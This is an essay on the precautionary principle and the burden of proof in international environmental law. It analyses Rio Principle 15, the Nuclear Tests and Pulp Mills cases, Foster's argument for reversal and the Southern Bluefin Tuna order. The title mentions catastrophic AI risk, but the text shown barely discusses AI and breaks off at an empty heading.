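# Precaution and the burden of proof in international environmental law, and the case for reversing it for catastrophic AI risk

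## Precaution, proof and the two kinds of burden

Under the precautionary approach, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Since about 1990, governments have written this approach into many environmental declarations and treaties. Some states and scholars derive a further rule from it, that whoever runs a dangerous activity should have to prove it safe. Some people who fear a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) want to apply that rule to AI developers.

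Suppose a state licenses a factory on its bank of a river it shares with another state. The second state depends on the fishery downstream and fears that the factory's waste will ruin it. Its biologists expect toxins to collect in the riverbed over twenty years, while the factory's engineers expect the current to carry them away. The measurements needed to settle the disagreement will not exist until the factory has run for a decade or two. If the second state sues, the court has to rule without them, and one side has to lose. Argentina brought a broadly similar case against Uruguay, which had authorised pulp mills on the river between them, according to the case summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law.

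The worried state would rely on the duty to prevent transboundary harm, which requires a state to take all appropriate measures to keep activities on its territory or under its control from causing significant harm in other states. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state can meet it by making proper efforts, even if harm occurs. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) add that the care a state owes rises with the hazard.

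### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof decides which party loses on a fact when the evidence does not settle it. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before a fact counts as proved, and it can vary from case to case. Amanda Bills, in a Lund University thesis, finds that judges at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, ask for "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" evidence of grave allegations and "sufficient" evidence in other types of case.

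The court does not put figures on these standards, but an invented example shows how they interact with the burden. Suppose the judges think it 60 per cent likely that the factory will ruin the fishery. If the standard is "more likely than not", the worried state wins whoever carries the burden, because harm is more likely than safety. If the standard is 75 per cent, whichever state carries the burden loses, because the worried state can show only a 60 per cent chance of harm and the licensing state only a 40 per cent chance of safety. In general, if the standard is *s* and the probability of harm is *p*, the burden decides the case whenever *p* lies between 1 − *s* and *s*. At a standard of 75 per cent, that range runs from 25 to 75 per cent. The burden therefore matters most when the standard is high, which widens the range, and the science is poor, which makes *p* more likely to fall within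 it.

The ordinary rule is that whoever asserts a fact must prove it. The International Court of Justice called this principle, *onus probandi incumbit actori*, "well-established" in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). It applies to each fact separately, and to both sides. If one state asserts that a factory's waste is toxic to fish, it must prove that; if the state that licensed the factory answers that the factory has a filter, the licensing state must prove that the filter exists. Under a reversed burden, the party accused of causing or risking harm must prove that its activity is safe or lawful, so the licensing state would lose if nobody could show what the waste does.

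### Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration

The best-known statement of precaution is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted by states at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The declaration does not bind states by itself, but treaties and regulations have since used its wording.

Under the first of Principle 15's two sentences, states are to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities". *The Role of International Law in the Promotion of the Precautionary Principle* (Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois, 2019) connects that phrase to each state's scientific knowledge and technical means, so every state must take some precaution, and richer states must take more. Under the second, more important sentence, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states are not to use a lack of full scientific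 certainty as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation.

Principle 15 applies when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A ruined fishery probably qualifies, but a bad smell does not. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists how serious the damage must be and how plausible the threat must be among the questions that the wording leaves open. Plausibility is the harder question for a court, because somebody has to show that a threat exists before the principle applies.

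The words "cost-effective" then weaken this rule. A government that can no longer use uncertainty as an excuse can still argue that a measure costs too much for what it achieves. What a measure achieves depends on how much harm it averts, which nobody knows, so some of the uncertainty that Principle 15 excludes returns through the cost calculation. Governments cared about such limits. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, recall that the United States insisted on qualifying the statement of precaution in the climate convention of the same year. That convention also includes a call for cost-effective policies.

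Principle 15 does not specify who must prove the threat, how strong the evidence must be, or what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. In the river dispute, it prevents the licensing state from answering that it will wait for better science before acting. That is a real constraint on the state, but it does not require the state to prove the factory safe. In its climate advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice quoted Principle 15 in full without attaching a rule of proof to it, and placed precaution among the principles that guide the interpretation and application of other rules.

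Some texts use the term precautionary "principle" and others, like Principle 15, use "approach". Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois observe that states choose the word on purpose, and that those that resist a general legal principle can often accept an approach. The two scholars find the difference mostly symbolic in practice.

### Three versions of precaution

Principle 15 is one of many formulations of the precautionary principle. *Precautions & nature* puts the number of definitions at twenty or more and finds them incompatible with one another. The most useful classification for questions of proof is Wiener and Rogers's, which has three main versions.

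The mildest version holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Principle 15 and the Bergen Declaration of 1990, which have almost the same wording, both take this form. It permits a government to regulate on incomplete evidence. Wiener and Rogers think this version is correct but limited. They point out that full certainty never arrives, so waiting for it is a bad reason to delay, but rejecting that reason does not settle what the government should do.

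A more demanding version holds that uncertainty requires action, or at least that a government should act once a threat appears, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. Wiener and Rogers object that nobody can know which measures would prevent a harm without knowing what causes it. This objection seems hasty in the river case, where closing the factory would certainly stop its waste. It is stronger where the fish are already dying and there are five possible causes.

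The most aggressive version of precaution forbids a risky activity until its proponent proves that it poses no risk, or an acceptable one. The difference matters because hardly any factory could prove that it poses no risk. Wiener and Rogers grant that the rule may draw information out of the party that can supply it most cheaply, but warn that it may over-regulate if the standard of proof is too demanding.

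Only the proof-of-safety version reverses a burden. Suppose there is no evidence about whether the factory's waste is harmful. Under the rule that uncertainty does not excuse inaction, the factory runs unless the government decides otherwise. Under the rule that threats require action, it also runs, because nobody has shown a threat. If the proponent must prove safety, the factory stays shut. The first two rules can lower the amount of evidence a worried party needs, or let it show risk instead of harm, but they don't help a party that has no evidence.

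The wording of the Wingspread statement also suggests that a duty to take precautions does not by itself shift the burden of proof. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, environmental campaigners and others from North America and Europe met to define the precautionary principle. They wrote that precautionary measures should be taken when an activity raises threats of harm, and added in a separate sentence that the proponent "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The second sentence would have been unnecessary if a duty to act already shifted the burden. The participants also did not speak for governments, which had adopted no such rule on the burden of proof at Rio six years earlier. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reports that most experts do not think the precautionary principle calls for specific measures such as bans or a reversed burden of proof.

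Whichever version a government adopts, it will make mistakes, and the version affects which kind. A false negative is a wrong finding of no harm, which might let a factory open and destroy a fishery. A false positive is a wrong finding of harm, which might keep a harmless factory shut. Requiring proof of safety reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Precautions can injure people too, so the choice is not always between losing money and losing lives or ecosystems. Wiener and Rogers argue that this leads to a paradox. A precautionary regulation is itself a human activity with possible side effects, so its proponent would first have to prove the regulation safe. The paradox applies to a rule that reverses the burden for all activities, but a rule limited to a named class of hazards avoids most of it.

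### Administrative and adjudicative burdens

A clear decision to make proponents prove safety still leaves open whether they must prove it to a regulator or in court. The administrative burden falls on someone who asks a regulator or treaty body for permission to act. For example, a company cannot sell a new medicine until it has satisfied the regulator that the medicine is safe enough. The adjudicative burden is the burden of proof between the parties to a case before a court or tribunal. Argentina carried that burden for the facts it asserted against Uruguay.

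Lawmakers can assign the administrative burden of proof more or less as they like. Several treaties require a state or company to show that its activity is acceptable before it may begin. Domestic law can instead place the burden on the regulator. In the *Benzene* decision of 1980, which Wiener and Rogers discuss, the US Supreme Court held that the federal workplace-safety agency had to demonstrate a "significant risk" before it could regulate.

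Ambrus (2012), in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof*, distinguishes decision-making between states from litigation. In decision-making, one familiar reading of precaution requires the proponent of an activity to show that it will not be harmful. States have argued that precaution has the same effect in litigation, but Ambrus wrote that they had "so far been unsuccessful". Seven years later, Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois still knew of no international court that had derived such a rule from precaution.

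The burden on a permit applicant differs from the burden on a state in a dispute with its neighbour, although the same reasons seem to support both: the operator knows the plant best and profits from it, so it should have to prove the plant is safe. An applicant has no right to act until the regulator agrees, so a refusal for lack of evidence leaves its position unchanged. But a state that licenses a factory on its own bank of a shared river does not need its neighbour's permission. The International Law Commission gives states likely to suffer harm a right to take part in managing the risk, but not a right to veto the project. If the licensing state lost every case in which it could not prove safety, its neighbour would hold something close to a veto for as long as the science remained unsettled.

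A regulator and a court also decide different things. The regulator deals with future conduct, and can ask for another study, require a filter or grant a permit for five years. A court that gives final judgment against a state finds that the state broke the law. A regulator can reasonably withhold a permit because the evidence is uncertain, but that uncertainty is a poor reason for a court to find a violation.

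The parties also differ, since a company applies for the permit but a state answers in the international court. This weakens the argument from superior knowledge, though it keeps some force because a state can order a company on its territory to hand over data and a neighbouring state usually cannot. The adjudicative burden could still be reversed despite these differences, but supporters of reversal need reasons that apply in court, and the practice of permit offices does not provide them.

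A treaty can help the worried state without changing the adjudicative burden. For example, a river treaty might forbid any new factory until the operator has shown it to be safe. If the licensing state issues a permit without asking for the evidence and its neighbour sues, the ordinary rule still requires the neighbour to prove its case. But the neighbour only has to prove that the treaty covers the factory and that the permit was issued without the required showing. It no longer has to prove that the waste will kill the fish, which would be harder.

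Kandala (2024), in *Contemporary International Environmental Law*, concludes that the burden has already shifted to the proponents of harmful activities, but does not keep permission to act separate from proof in court. The article's clearest examples concern permission, such as the 1988 convention on Antarctic minerals, with its compulsory assessment before any mining. For the courts, Kandala relies on remarks by individual judges writing separately, who do not speak for the court. The treaty examples are good evidence that states can agree to an administrative burden, but weak evidence about what a court should do when the parties have agreed to no such burden.

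In a draft report of 1 June 2001, the International Law Commission (2001) favoured complaining states in litigation, writing that the state of origin, where the hazardous activity takes place, must "shoulder a greater degree of burden of proof" than the complaining states if it needs to prove that it complied with its duties. The final commentary drops that sentence but keeps the passage just before it, on how care rises with hazard. Drafters cut sentences for many reasons, so the omission is only weak evidence that the Commission rejected the idea, but a state that wants a reversed burden cannot cite the final text for it. It also cannot cite the Institute of International Law's resolution *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), which makes precautionary measures part of due diligence where an activity may cause serious or irreversible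 harm but includes no rule on the burden of proof.

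## The argument for reversal, premise by premise

New Zealand argued for a reversed burden before the International Court of Justice in August 1995, two months after France announced a last series of eight nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France planned to set off the bombs in deep shafts drilled into the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa. New Zealand feared that the blasts would crack the rock and release radioactive waste into the ocean. It argued that, under the precautionary principle, a state planning a potentially damaging activity had to show in advance that no contamination would follow. New Zealand said that it should need only a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to support a claim if the other side does not answer it.

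The International Court of Justice never ruled on this argument. New Zealand could not start a new case, because France had withdrawn its consent to the court's jurisdiction after New Zealand sued in 1973 over nuclear tests. New Zealand relied instead on paragraph 63 of the 1974 judgment, which let it return to the court if the basis of that judgment were affected. In *Request for an Examination of the Situation in Accordance with Paragraph 63* (1995), the court held by twelve votes to three that the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests, so it declined to consider underground tests or any environmental law that had developed since 1974.

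One of the three dissenters did discuss the burden of proof. Weeramantry (1995), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*, described precaution as the law's answer to the fact that a state that fears irreversible damage often cannot prove it, because the state causing the danger holds the information. He wrote that when someone proposes to put radioactive waste into the sea and the danger is "within the bounds of reasonable possibility", the burden shifts to those who say the proposal is safe.

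The dissent is weaker authority for reversal than that sentence suggests. Weeramantry thought the reversed burden well enough established for the court to act on, but he himself left the burden on New Zealand and found that it had made out a prima facie case, which France could still rebut. Two of the texts he cited also concern what a state must establish before it acts, not which party to a lawsuit bears the burden of proof. One was a 1992 convention on the North-East Atlantic, which required France and the United Kingdom to report studies showing that any dumping of radioactive waste would be harmless. The other was Agenda 21, the action plan from the Rio conference.

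Stated generally, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The activity threatens serious and irreversible harm.
2. Science cannot settle whether the harm will happen before somebody has to decide.
3. The actor controls most of the evidence.
4. Wrongly allowing a harmful activity costs more than wrongly stopping a harmless one.
5. So the actor should bear the risk of non-proof, and lose if the evidence does not settle the matter.

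People who favour reversal rely on different premises. Those concerned with fairness between the parties stress the actor's control of the evidence, while those concerned with results stress the consequences of error.

### Serious and irreversible harm

The premise about harm seems to assume what is in dispute. If New Zealand first had to prove that the tests threatened serious harm, it would already have carried the burden it wanted France to carry. If it had to prove nothing, any state could stop a neighbour's project by describing a disaster. France made a similar complaint in 1995, when it accused New Zealand of imagining "disasters of Hollywoodian proportions".

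A defender of reversal can answer by separating how bad the harm would be from how likely it is. The two governments agreed on some of the facts about severity. Both told Weeramantry that plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so nobody could expect a large leak to fade within a human lifetime. They disagreed about whether the waste would escape. A claimant can therefore prove the severity of a harm in the ordinary way, and then need only show that its likelihood meets a low threshold, such as Weeramantry's "reasonable possibility". This screens out claims about invented disasters, as long as the court enforces the threshold, and the claimant still has something to prove under a reversed burden.

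The term "irreversible" also needs care, because a fishery may recover in forty years while a cancelled factory may never be built. A court should ask how long the damage would last and how much it would cost to undo, both if the activity goes ahead and if it is stopped.

### Science that arrives too late

Weeramantry thought no one could tell from the available science how many more explosions Mururoa could withstand. It might survive a thousand or be near its limit. Scientists who had visited the atoll gave only wide estimates of how long it would contain the waste. A mission led by Hugh Atkinson, a former director of New Zealand's National Radiation Laboratory, estimated in 1983 that water could leak from the blast cavities in less than 1,000 years. Jacques Cousteau's 1987 mission put the time at 100 to 300 years.

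But uncertainty is usually a reason to investigate, and it is not obvious why it should decide the case for either side. New Zealand partly accepted this when it asked the court, as an alternative to an outright ruling against the tests, to declare them unlawful until France had carried out an environmental impact assessment. Weeramantry observed that an assessment confirming France's view would have defeated New Zealand's claim. If a study can answer the question in time, a court can order one without reversing the burden of proof.

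Some questions, however, remain open after any study. No assessment carried out in 1995 could have confirmed that the rock would hold for tens of thousands of years, and the most direct way to test whether the atoll would survive another explosion was to set one off. Waiting is not neutral, because the activity has to continue or stop in the meantime. France had already carried out a test at Mururoa when the court's hearings opened on 11 September.

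A court can sometimes deal with the waiting period through provisional measures, binding orders that protect rights or the environment until it decides the case. New Zealand asked for such measures, and Ireland later combined a similar request with an argument for reversing the burden in its *MOX Plant* dispute with the United Kingdom. A temporary halt is a much smaller loss than a permanent ban, so the objection is strongest where a short study would settle the matter and weakest where the uncertainty will last for decades.

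### Evidence in the actor's hands

According to New Zealand, France had allowed only three limited scientific visits to Mururoa and none to Fangataufa, where it had set off the larger bombs. France had not published the locations of the test shafts. New Zealand had to build its case from the visitors' reports. Even a claimant with full access may struggle, because collecting scientific evidence of a risk is neither simple nor cheap, as Ambrus points out.

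According to Kandala, a party is usually given the burden of proof because it wants to change the status quo, has the best access to the information, or has more resources and power. France had better access and more resources, so both of those grounds favored giving it the burden. The status quo is less helpful because each side could claim it. New Zealand could cite an ocean free of the waste held inside the atolls, while France could cite two decades of underground testing.

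A critic can accept all this and still reject reversal. Secrecy seems to justify a duty to disclose, with an adverse inference against a state that refuses. That remedy is more precise than a reversed burden because it applies only to the facts the state is hiding. Under a reversed burden, a state that disclosed everything would still lose if it could not prove safety.

The defender answers that international judges cannot search a military site and may not know which documents to ask for. Under a reversed burden they don't need to know, because a state that stays silent loses and so has a reason to produce whatever evidence helps its case.

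The argument from control of the evidence works only for evidence that exists. France gave the court figures, including a radiation level of 262 micrograys a year at Mururoa against 900 in New Zealand. Those figures described the atoll at the time, and could not show whether the rock would survive more blasts or contain the waste for millennia. If France did not know that either, its control of the evidence was no reason to give it the burden of proof, and the case for reversal has to rest on the consequences of error.

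### The costs of the two errors

Take the factory on the shared river again. Let *p* be the probability that its waste ruins the fishery, *H* the loss if a harmful factory runs, and *B* the loss if a harmless one has to close. Letting the factory run has an expected loss of *pH*. Stopping it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. Stopping is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to:

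*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose a factory might ruin a fishery. Ruin would cost $900 million, and closing the factory needlessly would cost $100 million. The threshold risk for closure is then 100 divided by 1,000, or 10 per cent. At a 20 per cent risk of ruin, four in five closures would be needless, but the government should still close the factory, because the expected loss is $80 million with closure and $180 million without it. If the two losses were equal, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

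The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to this kind of reasoning in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and earlier work. He argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid both acting and not acting. A nuclear power station might have an accident, so precaution forbids building it. But a country without nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate, so precaution also forbids going without. On his account, the principle seems to give guidance only because people attend to some of the risks and overlook the others. Limiting a reversed burden to a named class of hazards avoids most of the paradox that Wiener and Rogers describe, but it doesn't avoid this problem, because a rule that covered only nuclear power could still lead a country to burn more coal.

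The philosopher Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the principle cannot guide decisions until someone specifies how severe the harm must be and how good the evidence for it must be. The same test must then apply to the precaution. If the precaution also fails, that version of the principle cannot justify it, but often the precaution passes. For example, there is a plausible way for unchecked warming to cause a catastrophe, but no equally plausible way for a gradual carbon tax to cause one.

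Steel's reply seems right, but it succeeds only where *H* is much larger than *B*. Where both options carry comparable dangers, as coal and nuclear power may, his test does not settle the choice. So a defender of reversal cannot simply describe the choice as one between the environment and money. They have to show that *H* is much larger than *B* for each case or class of activity, and they have to include in *B* any harm that the stopped activity would have prevented. France, for example, could have included harm to its national security.

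### Adding the standard of proof

The formula gives a reason to intervene even when the probability of harm, *p*, is low, but a court could do so without reversing the burden of proof. Reversal changes the outcome only when *p* lies between 1 − *s* and *s*, where *s* is the standard of proof, so how much it adds depends on that standard.

At a standard of 0.5, reversing the burden therefore changes the outcome only when the evidence is evenly balanced. The table shows the effect of reversal for the factory at a standard of 0.75, with losses in millions of dollars.

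| Probability of harm | Expected loss if it runs | Expected loss if it stops | Better decision | Result under ordinary burden | Result under reversed burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | Run | Runs | Runs |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | Stop | Runs | Runs |
| 40% | 360 | 60 | Stop | Runs | Stops |
| 60% | 540 | 40 | Stop | Runs | Stops |
| 80% | 720 | 20 | Stop | Stops | Stops |

Reversal corrects the decision at 40 and 60 per cent but not at 20 per cent, where the licensing state can still prove safety to the required standard although the factory is a bad bet. If *H* were 99 times *B*, the threshold for stopping would fall to 1 per cent, and the reversed burden would match that threshold only if the licensing state had to prove safety to a standard of 99 per cent. The standard of proof the court demands therefore matters a great deal for very large harms.

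If the two errors caused equal losses, reversal would correct the decision when the probability of harm was 60 per cent but make it wrong when the probability was 40 per cent. Reversal would then bring no general improvement, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that the losses are unequal.

The losses from wrong decisions alone give no reason to prefer reversal to a lower standard of proof. A court could leave the burden on the worried state and lower its standard from 75 to 25 per cent, and every result in the table's last column would stay the same. Weeramantry did something close to this when he asked New Zealand only for a prima facie case, and Judge Greenwood later argued for a less demanding standard in *Pulp Mills*.

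### What the model omits

Most importantly, the formula omits the burden's effect on who gathers evidence. It treats *p* as fixed, but *p* depends on what the parties have tried to find out. Under the ordinary burden, a licensing state that suspects studies would hurt its case does best to commission none, because a lack of evidence helps it. Under a reversed burden, the state loses without studies, so it has to pay for them, and the results may move *p* out of the disputed range.

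A lower standard of proof gives the licensing state a weaker incentive to produce evidence than reversal does. The state has no reason to respond until its neighbour has evidence of a 25 per cent risk, which the neighbour may never obtain without access to the site. This is the best reason to prefer reversal, and it comes from the premise about control of the evidence.

Reversing the burden also has drawbacks. A state that has to prove safety will look for studies that find it, and its neighbour will have less reason to fund independent ones. A court that reversed the burden would probably need its own experts to check the evidence it received.

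The model also needs a value for *p*, and judges may have no sound basis for one. If respectable scientists put the risk anywhere between 5 and 60 per cent, the formula gives no clear answer. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, defends a rule for such cases in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). He would choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about what they might gain by gambling, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. He limits the rule to realistic outcomes, which raises the question of proof again because somebody has to show that an outcome is realistic.

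The choice between running and stopping also leaves out intermediate options. A court might accept a filter, continuous monitoring or a year's delay, any of which could cut *H* sharply at a small cost.

Finally, *p* measures the chance of harm, and a state might run a 60 per cent risk and still meet its duty of due diligence. Proving the risk would then not prove a breach, whichever side had the burden of proof.

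### Foster's case for reversal in court

Someone could accept all four premises and still doubt that judges may reverse the burden of proof on their own. In *Reversing the burden of proof to give effect to the precautionary principle*, a chapter of her book on scientific disputes, Foster (2011), a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, argues that they may.

Foster's argument concerns international disputes about uncertain risks to health or the environment. In a review that shares the title of Foster's book, *Science and the Precautionary Principle in International Courts and Tribunals*, Orellana (2013) explains that the claimant in such a dispute usually wants the other state to change its behaviour rather than pay compensation. This limited scope helps Foster's argument because an order about future conduct resembles a regulator's decision more than a judgment on past wrongs does,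 so some of the reasons for treating courts differently from permit offices lose their force.

Foster's legal basis is the inherent powers of international courts, which a court has because it is a court, even if no treaty grants them. She holds that these may include a power to reverse the burden of proof where the sound administration of justice requires it. Orellana sets out the steps. Scientific uncertainty can prevent a party from establishing its claim. If the claim concerns health or the environment, other states may also lose, because they share an interest in protecting both. A court exists partly to serve those shared interests, and it may have to reverse the burden to do so.

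Foster also appeals to fairness. On her account, judges developed the burden-of-proof rules to provide certainty and treat the parties fairly, and both aims still leave judges considerable discretion. Requiring each side to prove what it asserts is fair if both can obtain the evidence, but much less so if one side has denied the other access to the test site.

A more theoretical objection is that courts should apply valid law to true facts, and a reversed burden lets them rule against a state without establishing the facts. Foster answers with what she calls an extended rationalist view of adjudication. On this view, accuracy matters, but procedural fairness and the protection of health and the environment can sometimes override it. She could add that the ordinary burden also lets courts rule without establishing the facts, since a claimant loses when the facts are unknown.

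Foster also observes that rules about the burden and standard of proof are not purely procedural. This supports her view that judges should consider environmental values when they apply such rules, but it makes inherent powers a weaker basis for reversal, because a power to manage proceedings is easier to accept than a power to change who wins. International courts also depend on the consent of states, and a government that expects to lose for lack of proof can withdraw its consent, as France did during New Zealand's first case.

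#### Certainty and the threshold for reversal

Foster concedes that reversal at first looks inconsistent with legal certainty. A state that licensed a factory under the ordinary rule may not have kept the records it would need to prove the factory safe. She answers in general terms that fairness and the need for protection can justify reversal in this class of dispute.

Orellana also proposes limits on reversal. In her view, whether a court should reverse the burden depends partly on the substantive rule in the case. Rules against pollution or the unsustainable use of a resource are good candidates because they already require states to act against potential harm. Courts would then apply one minimum threshold for scientific uncertainty and another for harm, so that a trivial doubt or a trivial harm would not trigger a reversal.

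Reviewers mostly welcomed the book. Thomas (2014), in *Addressing the Turn to Science in International Law*, called it an ambitious contribution for drawing together the practice of several courts. Orellana is also favourable, but he sees a difficulty with the thresholds for uncertainty and harm. International law has only broad formulas for these, and he thinks states would struggle, both in theory and politically, to agree on anything more specific in advance, because each dispute concerns a different area of unsettled science. He would have the courts set the thresholds.

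That solution weakens Foster's answer on certainty, because a state might learn the threshold only from the judgment that applied it. A court could reduce the unfairness by announcing the reversal early in the case and giving the state time to collect evidence. But this would not help a state that needed to take baseline measurements before the factory opened and did not.

#### The presumption that states comply

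International courts presume that a state is complying with its obligations until someone shows otherwise, and a reversed burden seems to presume the opposite. Kandala reports Jonathan Wiener's warning that reversal would move environmental law from "innocent until proven guilty" to "guilty until proven innocent".

The comparison with criminal law is loose, since a court that tells a state to modify a factory is not punishing anyone. Kandala replies that society can expect those who create a danger to pay for assessing it. But that expectation does not justify finding that they broke the law when the assessment is inconclusive.

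Foster treats the presumption, like certainty, as a consideration that other values can outweigh in disputes of this kind. States may find a narrower answer easier to accept. A court can presume that a government acted lawfully and in good faith without presuming that its factory is safe, because good faith is not evidence about what toxins do in a riverbed. When deciding what the state must do from now on, the court could then reverse the burden of proof on the scientific question, while still requiring the claimant to prove any past breach in the ordinary way. Most claimants in these disputes want a change of conduct, so they would lose little by this compromise.

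## Emergency orders under scientific uncertainty: Southern Bluefin Tuna and MOX Plant

A state that fears irreversible damage may need a court to act long before it can hear the full evidence. Article 290 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea allows courts to order provisional measures, which the parties must obey promptly. Australia and New Zealand used it in 1999 to challenge Japan's tuna fishing, and Ireland used it in 2001 to challenge a British nuclear plant. All three states invoked precaution, but only the order in the tuna case stopped the challenged activity.

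### The test in article 290

Under article 290, a court that appears, at first sight, to have jurisdiction over a dispute may order measures appropriate to preserve the parties' rights or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. The International Court of Justice, by contrast, asks whether a party's rights risk irreparable damage. Serious harm is easier to show than irreparable harm, and under article 290 harm to the marine environment is enough even if it is not harm to a party's rights.

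Many disputes under the convention go to arbitrators, whom the parties may take months to appoint. In the meantime, a party can ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a standing court in Hamburg, for emergency orders. To grant them, ITLOS must find that the arbitrators would probably have jurisdiction and that the urgency of the situation requires the orders. The arbitrators can later change or revoke them.

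*Separate Opinion of Judge Treves*, from the tuna case, divides urgency into two parts. The first is timing, so a matter is not urgent if the arbitrators could grant the same measures soon enough. The second is the quality of the threatened harm. Article 290 does not specify how likely that harm must be or who must prove it.

### The tuna and the experiment

Southern bluefin tuna can live for forty years, mature late and spawn only in waters south of Java, so the stock recovers slowly from overfishing. Boats caught more than 81,000 tonnes in 1961. Australia's agent told ITLOS that by 1999 most assessments put the breeding stock at 6 to 12 per cent of its original size. Biologists commonly treat anything below 20 per cent as serious overfishing.

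Australia, Japan and New Zealand began to limit their catches of southern bluefin tuna in the 1980s. In 1989 they agreed on a total of 11,750 tonnes a year, with 6,065 for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. A 1993 treaty created a Commission to set these quotas, but its decisions had to be unanimous. *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Shearer* recounts that Japan wanted a higher total and the other two refused, so the 1989 quotas remained the last that all three had accepted.

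In 1998 Japan started an experimental fishing programme on top of its old quota. Its boats caught an extra 1,464 tonnes that July and August. In June 1999 they began another season, planning to catch about 2,000 tonnes, a third of Japan's quota. Japan intended to continue in 2000 and 2001. Australia and New Zealand began arbitration in July 1999 and asked ITLOS to stop the experiment at once.

All three governments agreed that the stock was severely depleted and at its lowest recorded level, but they disagreed about whether it had begun to recover. Much of the evidence came from the catch rates of Japanese longline boats, which trail lines of baited hooks and covered only part of the tuna's range for part of the year. The stock was probably stable or growing if the tuna were just as dense in the other waters, but stable or shrinking if those waters had no tuna. Japan proposed to fish there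 to find out which was true. Four independent scientists, chosen jointly by the three governments, supported an experiment of this kind.

The applicants doubted that Japan's experiment could answer the question. Their counsel, James Crawford, told ITLOS that 76 per cent of the 1998 fishing effort had gone into recently fished waters and only 3 per cent into the vast remote areas. Japan replied that its boats had fished the recently fished waters in months when no commercial boats did, and that those months were also a gap in the data.

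The parties' forecasts differed more. The Commission wanted to restore the parental stock to its 1980 level by 2020. Japan's models put the chance of this at nearly 70 per cent, while Australia's and New Zealand's put it much lower. Crawford argued that the models predicting recovery matched past catches poorly, and that once scientists corrected for this, all three countries' forecasts made recovery unlikely. John Beddington, a population biologist whom the applicants called as an expert, said he would advise smaller catches even without relying on the precautionary principle.

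Japan's best reply was that in May 1999 Australia had been ready to accept a joint experiment of 1,200 to 1,500 tonnes. The two sides were about 500 to 800 tonnes apart, in a fishery where boats from all countries had caught about 17,000 tonnes the year before. Such a small gap is hard to reconcile with a belief that 2,000 tonnes might destroy the stock, although the applicants could still object to an experiment whose design they had not approved.

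### How much the applicants had to show

Crawford argued that his clients needed to show only that their concerns were "reasonable or plausible". He reasoned that a halt would merely postpone some of Japan's fishing if Japan was right about the recovery, whereas the extra catch might contribute to a collapse if Japan was wrong. No later cut in Japan's quota could replace the lost fish.

Japan's counsel, Robert Greig, told ITLOS that this standard was far too low and that the applicants had to prove an urgent threat of irreparable damage. He denied that any such damage was possible, because Japan had promised that if the experiment harmed the stock, it would stop the experiment and subtract the experimental catch from its future quotas. The independent scientists agreed that lower quotas could make up for "any detectable negative effects". According to the ITLOS summary of its response, Japan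 also claimed that it would suffer irreparable loss itself, because stopping the programme midway would ruin the research.

Japan's promise to make up for the experimental catch was weaker than it looked, because someone would first have to show that the experiment had caused a decline. Other countries' boats were catching about 5,000 tonnes a year, the stock fluctuated naturally, and scientists could not agree on its present size. Nobody could have traced the damage to the experiment, so Japan could have kept its promise in good faith without ever reducing its catch. The parties would have faced the burden of proof again a few years later, on a question even harder to settle.

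Neither applicant asked the tribunal to reverse that burden. Australia's attorney-general argued that states facing serious risk and real uncertainty must err on the side of caution, but he also said the existing science was enough to win the case without the precautionary principle.

### The order of 27 August 1999

Twenty-two judges decided ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999). They found that the arbitrators would probably have jurisdiction and ordered six measures, each addressed to all three states.

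| Measure | Votes |
|---|---|
| Do nothing to aggravate or extend the dispute | 20–2 |
| Do nothing to prejudice the arbitrators' eventual decision | 20–2 |
| Keep annual catches within the last agreed quotas, taking account of the 1999 experimental catch | 18–4 |
| Conduct no experimental fishing unless the others agree or the catch counts against the quota | 20–2 |
| Resume negotiations without delay | 21–1 |
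| Seek agreement with the other states and entities fishing for the tuna | 20–2 |

The applicants got most of what they wanted. They had asked the tribunal to deduct the experimental catches of both 1998 and 1999 from Japan's quota, but it addressed only the 1999 catch. They had also asked for an order to act consistently with the precautionary principle. The tribunal made no such order and did not mention the principle in its reasons.

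In paragraph 77 of those reasons, the judges held that the parties should act with "prudence and caution" to ensure that effective conservation measures prevented serious harm to the stock. In paragraph 79 they noted that scientists were uncertain which measures would conserve it, and that the parties disagreed about whether past measures had helped. In paragraph 80 they said they could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", but found that measures were urgently needed to preserve the parties' rights and "avert further deterioration" of the stock.

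So the tribunal acted without establishing that the danger existed. Japan admitted that the stock had declined over decades, but denied that the decline was continuing or that its experiment would add to it. The judges did not reject either denial, nor did they explain how probable further deterioration had to be before they could act. Several of them addressed that question in separate opinions.

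### Four judges on urgency and precaution

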